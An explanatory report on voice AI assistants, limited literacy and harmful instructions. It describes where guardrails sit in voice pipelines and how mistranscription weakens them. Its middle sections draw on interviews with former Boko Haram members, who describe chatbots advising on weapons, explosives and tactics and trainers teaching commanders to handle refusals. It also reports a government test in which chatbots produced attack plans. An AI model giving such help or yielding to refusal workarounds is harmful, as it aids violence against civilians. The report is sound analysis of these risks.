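# Voice AI assistants and harmful instructions to people with limited literacy

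## Voice assistants, limited literacy and the steps from a question to an injury

A voice assistant is software that takes a spoken question and speaks its answer. The term covers the first smart speakers as well as the voice modes of today's chatbots. For people who cannot read, such software opens up information that used to come only as text, and that has given rise to a disputed claim: a person who cannot read can now ask a machine aloud for something dangerous and hear how to do it. (A former member of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told a University of Cambridge researcher that one could type such a question or speak it, ADF Magazine reports.)

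The claim involves voice interaction, users with limited literacy, and actual harm, which researchers usually study separately. There is little evidence on all three together, so what each result shows depends on which of them the researchers measured.

### Three designs and where a safety check can sit

Early assistants gave answers that people had already written. A speech recogniser turned the question into text, a second program matched that text to a request it could handle, and a synthetic voice read out a stored reply or a passage from a web page. *X-Talk* (2025) describes this sequence of recognition, language understanding and speech synthesis as common in products from Google, Apple and Amazon. Because the answers already exist, the natural time to check them for danger is when the system selects one. Editors can vet stored replies because there is a fixed number of them, and a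 filter can reject a web page before the voice reads it. The web is much harder to vet, and in 2021 an Amazon speaker read a ten-year-old a dangerous dare it had found online.

In the second design, a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, takes over the middle step. In the original ChatGPT Voice, one model transcribed the speech, a language model wrote a response, and a third model spoke it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that most practical spoken systems still follow this pattern. The answer is newly generated and no editor has seen it, but it exists as text before anyone hears it, which gives a developer two good places for a check. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, suggests running policy checks on the transcript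 before the language model responds, and producing speech only once the system has an approved answer.

The transcript is the weak point in a chain. Turning speech into text discards the characteristics of the speaker's voice, and early mistakes grow as they pass through later steps, which *ChipChat* (2025) calls error accumulation. If the recogniser transcribes the question incorrectly, the check runs on the wrong text.

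The third design uses a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was of this type. Its successor GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can also listen and speak at the same time. This design doesn't need finished text between question and answer, so the safety checks run alongside the conversation. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a guardrail (a separate program that looks for content that breaks a rule) checks a running transcript of the model's speech, by default every 100 characters, and cuts the answer off if it finds something. Speech takes longer to play than its transcript takes to generate, so the cut often, but not always, comes before the user hears the unsafe part.

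Checking the question is harder in this design because a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech, and the transcript can arrive after the model has begun to answer. OpenAI advises developers to treat the transcript as a rough guide to what the user said. Developers can hold back the reply until they have screened the question, though this presumably slows the conversation.

OpenAI monitors both the user and the assistant during GPT-Live conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), when the system detects something unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, offer support resources in text, or end the conversation in higher-risk cases. GPT-Live also passes harder questions to a text model in the background, and that model's output reflects its own safety training. The support resources in text don't help a user who cannot read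 them, a small example of how easily a safeguard can assume literacy.

A check can also work on the sound itself. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built a guardrail in which one part picks up cues such as a child's voice from the raw audio, and the other transcribes the speech and judges the words. In a voice assistant, it can screen both the user's speech and the reply. Their benchmark has more than 10,000 labelled audio clips in 17 languages, and many of the clips are synthetic speech. The study measured how well guardrails spot unsafe audio and involved no listeners, so it provides no evidence about literacy or injury.

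The second and third designs are less distinct than this account suggests. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with chains that used the same underlying language model. Ultravox, a speech model, was nearly indistinguishable from its matching chain, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. Chains did better in background noise, which matters if someone asks a question in a kitchen with the tap running.

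### Who has limited literacy

OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. The figure does not show how many of them could not have typed instead.

Limited literacy means being unable to read and write, or reading too poorly to use written instructions and warnings. Each half of that definition roughly matches an international statistic.

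UNESCO counted 739 million adults and young people without basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a page from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used this figure in September. Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, a presentation for the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, sets a low standard for literacy, defining it as the ability to read and write, with understanding, a short and simple sentence about one's everyday life. Some of the data come from tests, and some from what people report in a census or household survey. By this measure, 88% of the world's adults were literate in 2024, but only 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

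The best source on how many adults have limited literacy is a test that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs about every ten years. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that in the latest round, 26% of adults aged 16 to 65 scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, on average across the participating OECD countries and economies. About 17% were at Level 1 and 9% below it. The combined share ranged from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile.

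Most of these people can read to some extent. At Level 1, an adult can understand a short text and find information in it if the cue is explicit. Below Level 1, adults can manage single sentences and, in most cases, short simple paragraphs. Either group could struggle with a dense warning label. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* also gives a higher figure, 31%, but that includes people who are weak only with numbers, so 26% is the right figure for reading. It cannot be added to UNESCO's count because the two differ in threshold, age range and countries. Neither figure covers spoken answers or harm.

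Three other conditions often get mixed up with limited literacy.

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use information about health. A fluent reader may lack it and misjudge a dose, while someone who never went to school may know which plants are poisonous. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) warns that basic literacy rates do not show whether a person can read health instructions. The UNESCO figure therefore understates how many people would struggle with a medicine leaflet.

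Statisticians measure digital skill separately from literacy, by asking whether people have recently done certain things with a computer or phone. The UN Statistics Division reports that 84% of internet users in countries with data have at least basic skills in communication, but only 57% do in safety. Many people who can send a voice message may not know how to judge the reply.

Not speaking the local language is a third matter. In the OECD survey, 1.7% of respondents could not take part in the full interview because of a language barrier and answered a short questionnaire in their own language instead. Of these, 91% were born abroad, and 31% had a post-secondary qualification or higher. Many of them presumably read well in another language, yet the survey places almost all of them at the bottom of its scale. Voice assistants can create the opposite problem, because a person who has never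 learned to read may be fluent in a language that the assistant handles badly. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Live may have gaps in fluency in certain languages.

### Six steps from a question to an injury

Six things have to happen for a spoken question to end in an injury. In a hypothetical case, a woman who cannot read has a stained bath and two bottles of cleaner, and she wants to know whether she can pour both into one bucket. The right answer is no, because the mixture would give off a harmful gas.

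1. She asks the question. She might ask a neighbour instead, or use one bottle as she always has. Her son might operate the phone for her, which makes him an intermediary, and he might read the label while he is at it.
2. The assistant hears her correctly. Running water, her accent or an unfamiliar brand name can spoil this step, and the assistant may then ask her to repeat herself or talk about something else entirely.
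3. It gives a dangerous answer, meaning one that could injure someone if she followed it. A good assistant would tell her to keep the bottles apart, and the chain would end there. A guardrail might also catch a bad answer partway through.
4. She understands it. She may lose the thread of a long reply, or the assistant may speak a language she only half knows.
5. She follows it. Perhaps she doubts the advice, or one of the bottles turns out to be empty.
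6. Someone is hurt. With an open window and a small amount of each cleaner, she may get away with a cough.

The steps multiply. Once she has asked, the chance of an injury along this route is

P(heard correctly) × P(dangerous answer, if heard) × P(understood, if dangerous) × P(followed, if understood) × P(someone hurt, if followed)

If each of those five chances were one in two, one question in 32 would end in an injury. The numbers are made up, but they show why a high rate of dangerous answers need not mean a high rate of injuries. The third and fourth factors together make up uptake, the share of dangerous answers that people act on. A laboratory test of an assistant's answers usually stops at the second factor, so it does not measure uptake.

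The formula also leaves out some routes to injury. Suppose the recogniser mishears the name of one cleaner as that of a harmless product. The assistant then says yes, which is correct for the question it received but dangerous for the woman in the bathroom. Or the assistant correctly says that she must never combine the two, but a passing lorry drowns out "never", so she combines them and is injured even though the answer was safe.

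Speech may make that last kind of failure more likely, because a listener cannot skim back over a reply to find the warning. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) argues that when a model responds by voice to someone in distress, the short turns of conversation leave less room than text does, so a protective reply has to leave out the sympathy, the warning of the risk, the statement of who is at fault, or the plain instruction. The argument is not directly about limited literacy, but a person who cannot read a written version afterwards is most at risk if the warning is left out.

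### Misuse and accidental harm

The woman with the bucket asked in good faith, so if she or a child in her care breathes the gas, the harm is accidental. Harm caused by someone who asks in order to hurt others is misuse. The six steps apply to both, but limited literacy affects different steps in each.

The concern about misuse is that a voice assistant might give instructions to someone who wants to hurt others but cannot read a manual. Limited literacy matters most at the first step, where it used to prevent such a person from getting an answer. Later errors tend to protect the intended victims, since an attempt based on a misheard question or a half-remembered procedure will usually fail.

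Limited literacy does not protect people from accidental harm. The woman cannot read the warning on the bottle, which could have contradicted the assistant. Her limited literacy therefore matters most at the fifth step, when she decides whether to go ahead without a source of advice that a reader would have. Errors along the way can create the danger rather than remove it, as happened with the misheard cleaner and the lost "never".

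An assistant's refusal to answer also has different effects in the two cases. It stops a would-be attacker at the third step, at least for that attempt. It leaves the woman without an answer, and she still has a stained bath and two bottles she cannot tell apart by their labels.

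## The case that speech puts dangerous instructions within reach of people who cannot read

A person who wants to build a weapon from a written manual has to find the manual, read it, often in a foreign language, and work out how it applies to the materials at hand. Someone who cannot read may learn little from it beyond what the pictures show. People who are alarmed by voice assistants argue that being unable to read has kept some would-be attackers from learning how to do harm, although nobody planned it as a safeguard, and that a voice assistant removes this obstacle, perhaps in the only language the person knows.

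Someone who cannot read could always learn from another person, but potential teachers may refuse, live in another country, or go to the police. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes two ways in which future AI could raise the risk of terrorist bombings. It could give plotters better help than they could otherwise get, and it could make them harder to detect, partly because they would have less need to contact other people for support. The argument is about plotters in general, but it seems to apply with more force to those who cannot read, because they have had to go through other people, any of whom might have raised the alarm, while literate plotters could already study alone.

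The case for alarm is stronger when it rests on an assistant's ability to hold a conversation, and not only on the fact that its users don't have to read. Videos and recorded lectures don't require reading either, and if spoken instruction alone were enough to put dangerous instructions within reach of people who cannot read, the cassette player would already have done so.

### A manual and a coach

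Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, distinguishes between a manual and an interactive coach. A manual gives everyone the same words, and its author has to guess what the reader already knows and owns. A coach can ask the user what they know and own, suggest what to try next when a step goes wrong, and find an easier explanation when the first is too hard. A video is a manual in this sense, even though it needs no reading.

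Coaching is probably more useful to someone who cannot read. A literate person who gets stuck on a written guide can look up an unfamiliar word or search for a better guide. A person who cannot read and gets stuck on a video can replay it or give up. With a voice assistant, they can ask what a word means. They can also ask it to repeat the whole answer, which partly makes up for not being able to skim back over it.

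There is some evidence that attackers value this kind of help. Antonia Juelich, the Cambridge researcher who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, told AFP that jihadists had long drawn on the internet and experienced commanders. In her view, the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that Broekaert and Webber, who examined terrorist plots from 2025, also found plotters using AI for interactive guidance.

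Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) puts the count at more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths. These links do not establish that AI caused the deaths, and the totals do not separate spoken from typed questions or show whether the attackers could read. Tech Against Terrorism has also tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, so the benchmark tested whether models would provide instructions more than whether they would guide someone through them.

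One episode from Juelich's interviews shows the difference. The Nigerian army had dug trenches around its bases. A former member told her that fighters got the idea of jumping the trenches on motorcycles from a film, then used AI to learn how. People who cannot read can watch a film, but they cannot ask it about a particular motorcycle and a particular trench. The jump was still dangerous with the AI's advice. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made it across.

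For established groups, the gains from AI are probably modest. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, put them at 5% or 10%, maybe 20%, in Byman, Bacon and Juelich's *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a podcast from the security publication Lawfare. These figures are her impressions, and nobody has measured the gains. But Bacon also noted that the groups discussed are mostly mature and already know how to do the things AI helps with, and she wondered how fast a group would develop if it had relied on AI from the beginning.

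The alarmed view extends Bacon's question to individuals. If uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, is greatest for those who start with the least, then people who have never been able to use a manual might gain more than anyone. This is plausible for simple tasks but much less so for hard ones, because a complete beginner may not know which question to ask or recognise a bad answer. Bacon's worst cases include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, and she chose them because they already had scientific skill.

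### The Boko Haram interviews

The most detailed evidence for the alarmed view is Juelich's *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the movement's rival factions. One is ISWAP, the West African branch of Islamic State, and the other is JAS, short for Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s.

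The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports, so at least some of them had been closer to the technology than ordinary fighters. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and she says it still took a lot of trust-building before anyone would talk. Earlier research relied mostly on what jihadists left online, where propaganda is easier to find than details of daily life in a camp. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

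Press accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while France 24 dates the most recent to mid-2025. The best authority is Juelich (2026), who writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives 2025 and 2026.

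The earlier dates probably come from confusing when the interviews took place with the period they describe. Juelich says in the Lawfare podcast that the interviews cover 2023 to early or mid-2025. However, only one of the former militants could speak about 2025, according to eNCA, and most of the AI use dates from 2024, according to ASIS. The report therefore describes chatbots from roughly two years before it came out, and any voice feature the former militants used was older than GPT-Live.

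Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described asking for help with weapons, explosives and tactics before an attack, with adjustments during it, and with working out what had gone wrong afterwards. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 people where it had once sent 200.

Juelich's account of captured weapons best shows what the chatbots replaced. Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from soldiers. When fighters brought back something unfamiliar, they used to ask around their network and then wait for Islamic State operatives to reply or for a trainer to arrive in person. Now a commander types in the details and gets an answer at once. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one commander told her. This is the coach argument from a user's point of view, although the commander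 was typing to the chatbot, not speaking to it.

Foreign operatives taught the commanders to use these systems. HSToday reports that former ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of which brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers projected the software onto a big screen. They supplied accounts, paid subscriptions and laptops with encryption software. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) also reports that they supplied the laptops. JAS had its own training through different jihadist contacts. Trainers also taught people how to deal with refusals, which former members described as a manageable obstacle.

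Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people behind the front line. Members put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, managed the accounts and trained commanders. Outside the units, only commanders of middle rank and above could use the tools, Juelich told Byman and Bacon, consistent with the group's rules on phones and the internet. Boko Haram relies heavily on coercion and does not trust its foot soldiers. Ordinary fighters passed questions to a commander or a unit member, who asked the chatbot and sent the answer back.

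This rule complicates the argument about literacy. That argument concerns people like the ordinary fighter, but he reached the chatbot through an intermediary, so he did not need to read or to talk to a machine. An alarmed reader could see this as worse, because one literate operator can relay answers to a whole camp by word of mouth. But his commanders' distrust kept the fighter from using the tools himself, and a voice mode would not have changed their minds.

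HSToday sets out the report's limits. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack the group could not have carried out otherwise. Nor did she test whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards. Some of her interviewees went further, telling her that AI was crucial in arming drones because it gave them specific answers after they had tried the internet and foreign advisers. But the fighters had been experimenting for a long time with help from all these sources, and an interview cannot establish how they would have fared without AI. Juelich herself says it is hard to credit AI when a group grows stronger, because so many other factors are at work.

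AI companies responded that their safeguards have improved since the period she studied. Juelich welcomes the improvements but thinks they are insufficient. Her December article opens with a newer test by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

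### Speech, language and literacy in the interviews

The only evidence on speech is a remark by a former member of the group, quoted in ADF Magazine: "You type in the question or use your voice." The former member also said that the group used it a lot, but "it" seems to mean AI in general. The remark shows that at least one member knew the question could be spoken. It is unknown how often anyone did so, or whether those who did could have typed instead.

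Most of the other details suggest typing. The trainers brought laptops, and commanders typed in details of captured weapons. Neither HSToday's long summary of the findings nor Juelich in the Lawfare podcast mentions speech or literacy. It is also unclear how many of the 27 could read. Commanders and technical specialists were presumably more likely to be literate than the fighters under them, so even a clear statement that they spoke to the chatbots would not show that speech made the instructions accessible to people who could not read.

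Juelich said that members apparently wrote their prompts mostly in English and Arabic, which suggests that the operators had some command of a language used well beyond the region. She found that the models also scored fairly high in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria, especially on accuracy. This supports the alarmed view, because a Hausa speaker who has never learned to read might then need neither English nor a literate commander. However, a voice assistant also has to recognise Hausa as people actually speak it, and a good score on written questions would not guarantee that.

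Safeguards may be weaker in languages with little written material online. Bacon mentioned early research in which models refused much less often in Somali, for which developers have relatively little data. If the same is true of other such languages, some of the people least able to read English instructions would also be refused least often. That worry is reasonable, but it does not depend on whether the person types or speaks.

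These systems were useful to Boko Haram because its users had trainers and ongoing support. A person who could speak to the assistant in their own language would still lack that network. Other extremists trade advice in writing. DW reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, found channels on the messaging app Telegram where extremists shared prompts and links to chatbot conversations. Someone who cannot read would struggle to use such a channel alone. The case for misuse is therefore strongest where a group has a few skilled operators who obtain the answers and many others who hear them.

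### Errors that a listener cannot check

The alarmed view also covers accidental harm, which can happen without trainers, secret accounts or intent to hurt anyone. Any assistant sometimes gives a wrong answer, and a person who cannot read has fewer chances to catch it.

A parent might ask a voice assistant how much medicine to give a feverish child. A literate parent can compare the answer with the label on the bottle. If the dose sounds odd, they can check the on-screen transcript to see whether they misheard, or search for a second source. A parent who cannot read might ask a neighbour, if one is available, or ask the assistant again. Asking again helps if the parent misheard, but if the assistant gave the wrong dose, it may well repeat it.

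A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *d* be the chance that the assistant gives a dangerous answer. Suppose the listener has *n* independent ways to check it, and each catches the error with probability *c*. Then the chance that a question leads to a dangerous answer that nobody catches is

*d* × (1 − *c*)ⁿ

If each check catches half of all errors, a parent with three checks misses one dangerous answer in eight, while a parent with one check misses one in two, four times as many from the same assistant. A developer who measured only *d* would rate the product equally safe for both.

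The numbers are invented, and real checks are rarely independent, since a website may contain the same error as the assistant. The difference also disappears if literate parents never look at the label. Its true size depends on how much people trust spoken answers and how often they check them, and experiments with users would need to measure both.

Boko Haram's experience is the closest thing to a real example in these interviews. Juelich said its members got false answers and told her they still had to supplement the chatbots with their own brains. In some incidents, people died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. She added that the cause is unclear, because the instructions may have been wrong or somebody may have carried them out badly.

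Unlike the parent, those users had received training, could compare several chatbots and could call on foreign experts, yet they may still have missed mistakes. However, small errors are more dangerous with explosives than in many household tasks, and the people who died were not asking in good faith, so their deaths don't show how often an ordinary question leads to an injury.

The same coaching that helps an attacker could protect the parent or make things worse. An assistant that asks the child's age and what the bottle looks like may correct its own first answer. But if it starts from the wrong dose, its later advice on when to give more may rest on the same figure, and the parent has no leaflet to compare it with.

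## The sceptical reading of these reports

People may doubt the alarmed reading of the Boko Haram interviews for any of three reasons. They may think the events did not happen, or did not happen as the former fighters described them. They may accept the events but think the group would have done almost as well without chatbots. Or they may accept that chatbots helped Boko Haram but think literacy was irrelevant.

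These claims need different evidence. An AI company's account records could show whether the conversations took place, but not whether the bombs improved. Proof that the bombs improved would not show whether the person asking could read. The doubt about literacy has the most support, while the view that nothing happened at all would now be hard to defend.

### Whether the users could read

In these interviews, speech comes up only in ADF Magazine, where the former member says that one could type a question or speak it. Al Jazeera printed what seems to be the same remark without mentioning typing or speaking, in an article that Dominican Republic Post also published as *'Just ask Grok'* (2026). A sceptic can fairly say that the former member was explaining how easy the tool is to use, and that someone who mentions typing first can probably type.

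The people who had access were also unlikely to be the least educated. According to the Al Jazeera article, engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers staffed the AI units, and one former commander described unit members using a laptop to train senior commanders. People in such jobs have more often been to school, but it is a guess that these particular people had, and nobody has published a test of their reading.

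The best evidence on schooling in the insurgency comes from *Is Education Haram?*, a study by Bukar, Hoechner and colleagues that was not about AI. The researchers interviewed 45 former insurgents in Borno State, in north-east Nigeria, in 2021 and 2024. Of these, 27 had only religious education and one had none. The rest had attended primary or secondary school, and one held a diploma. The researchers found interviewees through contacts among local vigilantes and then through the interviewees' own acquaintances, so they do not claim that the group is representative. Its schooling was, however, roughly typical of the region.

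Attending a religious school does not show whether someone can read. A national survey that the researchers cite found that 76.6% of women and 45.7% of men aged 15 to 49 in Nigeria's North East could not read at all in 2008. But the survey tested only the Latin alphabet, and Islamic schools teach the Arabic one, so some of the people it counted as unable to read may be able to read Arabic script. Even so, learning to recite scripture presumably does little to prepare someone to ask a chatbot about a captured weapon.

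The interviews reveal more about who handled the devices. The nickname Boko Haram is usually translated as "Western education is forbidden", yet the group depended on people who had been to Western-style schools. One of them remembered fighters needing help to unmute their phones: "you see a grown-up man, but he cannot operate a phone properly." Another, who looked after phones and laptop security, said the insurgents searched nearby villages for people with schooling and forced them to join. According to a shorter account of the same research in The Conversation, members with little or no schooling held lower ranks and were more likely to be sent into combat.

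This supports the sceptics. If schooled members already ran the phones and laptops, the AI units look like a continuation of an old division of labour, in which literate members handled the technology and many of the fighters could not read. The study is an imperfect match because most of its interviews concern the years 2013 to 2015, long before ChatGPT, and only one group conversation was with former members of ISWAP. It also did not measure voice use or harm from anyone's answers, only schooling.

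The best reply uses the same facts. A man who cannot unmute his phone is the sort of person who might gain from talking to it. If a group has to abduct people who can operate its machines, software that needs no reading would remove a real obstacle. I find no flaw in that as an argument about what could happen, but the interviews contain no case of it.

### Whether the former fighters' accounts are reliable

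Everything known about these conversations comes from people's memories of them. One former commander clearly recalled seeing OpenAI's logo for the first time at a training session, but Chow can date the session only to 2023 or 2024.

Hearsay is probably a bigger problem than memory. Ordinary fighters got the chatbots' answers second-hand, so a fighter could honestly report that the AI had advised sending 20 people when he had only heard this from a commander. A commander might even have credited the AI with his own plan so that the plan would be harder to argue with. The problem is smaller for interviewees who had used the tools themselves.

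Former insurgents also have reasons to say too little and reasons to credit others with their knowledge. Bukar and colleagues warn that they may fear incriminating themselves, that some who surrender later rejoin and so choose their words carefully, and that memories of targeted killings by insurgents may keep others quiet. But a person who helped to make bombs may find it easier to say that a machine or a foreign trainer supplied the knowledge, and people will talk about AI if a researcher asks about it. "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," a former ISWAP commander said, according to the Al Jazeera article. That sounds like a boast, since other former members told Juelich that the chatbots sometimes refused, although it could be true if somebody always got an answer eventually.

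Juelich's design partly answers these objections. She held 57 interviews with 27 people, about two each on average, so she could return to a date or a detail and notice when a story changed. A second interview is good at exposing invention but does little to catch an honest mistake, because a person will repeat it in good faith.

Agreement between the two factions is stronger evidence. Former members of both ISWAP and JAS described outside trainers and dedicated AI units, and it is hard to see why members of rival groups would invent the same arrangement. They could have picked up each other's stories after leaving, perhaps in prison or in a rehabilitation programme, where most of Bukar and colleagues' interviewees had spent time. But it seems more likely that the training took place than that they were repeating a shared rumour.

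Agreement is a poorer guide to how much the chatbots helped, because two people can be impressed by the same tool and overrate it independently. People can also agree on something that is wrong. Two of the former insurgents in *Is Education Haram?* said that Abubakar Shekau, the movement's leader until 2021, learned English from captured teachers. A third said that Shekau had learned it much earlier, and a geographer at the University of Maiduguri pointed out that he had attended a college in Maiduguri that required English.

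AI companies and intelligence agencies may have facts of that kind about the chatbots. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies may detect suspicious behaviour by users and that agencies may have classified reports. She said interviews like Juelich's provide information that neither can easily collect, and called such evidence imperfect by itself but potentially very valuable in combination. A company with the right account logs could presumably also tell which questions people had asked aloud, which no interview has established.

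Until someone makes that comparison, the broad outline deserves more trust than the details. For instance, the AI units had between five and 20 members according to ASIS, but in the Al Jazeera article a former JAS commander describes one with 23. The discrepancy casts little doubt on the units' existence, but it would affect any calculation of how many people had access.

### Whether chatbots changed much

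Armed groups had bomb-makers, trainers and manuals long before they had chatbots. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, points out that a would-be attacker can fairly easily find bomb-making information elsewhere online. Yuri Neves of Moonshot asks whether AI provides anything that a person could not otherwise obtain.

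The fullest version of this argument is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Daniel Byman, who also discussed the interviews with Juelich on Lawfare's podcast, wrote it with the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian. They argue that a new type of bomb that does not explode embarrasses a group and wastes scarce time and money, and that repeated testing exposes its members to surveillance. Most groups also have little reason to experiment because the old methods work. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

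Byman and Subrahmanian also argue that much of the information an attacker might want already exists online, and that AI mainly organises it faster and fits it to the user. Many attacks fail for reasons other than a lack of information, such as stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and a chatbot cannot supply the trust, money and organisation that an advanced operation needs. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect groups to adopt AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

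Boko Haram only partly fits this description. It used ordinary commercial chatbots, as the brief would predict, but it was not very cautious about adopting AI. Juelich's report calls it one of the most adaptable armed groups, according to ASIS, and foreign trainers were teaching its commanders to use AI by about 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Eighteen fighters died training for the motorcycle jumps, which suggests that fear of dangerous experiments did not restrain the group much either.

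Byman and Subrahmanian also concede in the brief that one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorists is that less-trained people can do things that used to require experts. They expect lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent, and add that even small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks. This concession is about training rather than reading, but many people with limited literacy have had little training of any kind.

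Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden, calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). The Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes the Global Terrorism Index, uses the same phrase in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. Sceptics can quote the phrase to argue that AI creates no new kind of terrorism. But making an already powerful group even slightly more capable can lead to many deaths.

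The index records 20 attacks by ISWAP in 2024 and 92 in 2025, with 384 people killed in the 2025 attacks. This rise is weak evidence that the AI training led to more attacks, although the timing does not rule that out. Most of the AI use that the former members described dates from 2024, the quieter year, and an insurgency can grow for many reasons. Tricia Bacon's highest guess for the gain from AI was 20%. If we crudely take that to mean 20% more attacks, AI would account for four of the 72 additional attacks.

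Juelich replies that small gains combine. According to ASIS, she argues in her report that better recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communication reinforce one another, and that together they allowed complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, that no single improvement could have allowed alone. Small gains can multiply in this way. If an operation depends on four steps, each with its own chance of success, and AI makes each step 10% more likely to succeed, the whole operation becomes about 1.46 times (1.1⁴) as likely to succeed.

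That calculation assumes a gain at every step, but nobody has measured any of these gains. It also doesn't show that the operation required AI. An operation that no single improvement would make possible may still be possible without AI, if foreign trainers could have provided the same improvements. Juelich does not claim otherwise, as HSToday makes clear.

Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, gives a simpler answer in DW. He concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but says that AI makes finding it quicker and easier, so people who lacked the time, resources or ability can get further. Hadley does not mention reading, but it is one such ability. People who struggle to read may be unable to use written information that is "available online", so the sceptics' point about manuals is much weaker for them. They can still learn from videos and human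 teachers, so voice assistants should be compared with those.

### Plots with better records

Sceptics can also point to attacks for which investigators have chat logs as well as people's memories. According to DW, an expert told the UK Parliament in 2025 that court filings and forensic reports increasingly contain logs in which suspects ask for instructions or for approval of their views. These logs preserve the exact wording of the questions and answers, which interviews cannot do.

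The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* on 28 October 2026. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova examine twelve violent plots that chatbots supported, focusing on Europe and North America. They leave out propaganda, look at AI's role in preparing violence, and compare the plots with experts' assessments of how terrorists might misuse AI.

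The dataset includes only plots in which a chatbot played a part, so its twelve cases cannot show how many plotters use AI or whether those who do are more successful. The regional focus is an even greater limitation for studying literacy. Most adults in Europe and North America can read well enough to type a question, so the dataset would contain few people with limited literacy even if speaking to a chatbot made a great difference to such people elsewhere.

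The known details of individual cases mostly fit the sceptical view. According to DW, a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, which implies an ability to read. A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 is a less clear case. According to a report cited by CSIS, Indian investigators allege in their charge sheet that the main accused learned about making a rocket-type device from YouTube and ChatGPT. Watching videos doesn't require reading, but the allegation does not show that the accused had trouble reading or asked any questions aloud.

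These records show that literate attackers use chatbots, but they are a poor source of evidence about attackers who cannot read. Good records come from places with well-funded police and courts, where most suspects can read. Prosecutors are much less likely to obtain a chat log from an illiterate fighter in a forest camp. Speech may also be hard to identify in the logs, since voice assistants usually store spoken questions as transcripts, which can look just like typed text.

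### How the AI companies responded

According to ASIS, AI companies told the New York Times in July 2026 that their safety measures had improved significantly since the period Juelich studied. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it prohibits terrorist activity and designs its systems to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence. It can also disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic described its automated safeguards, threat investigation teams and partnerships with outside organisations, and said that "no single company can counter these threats alone".

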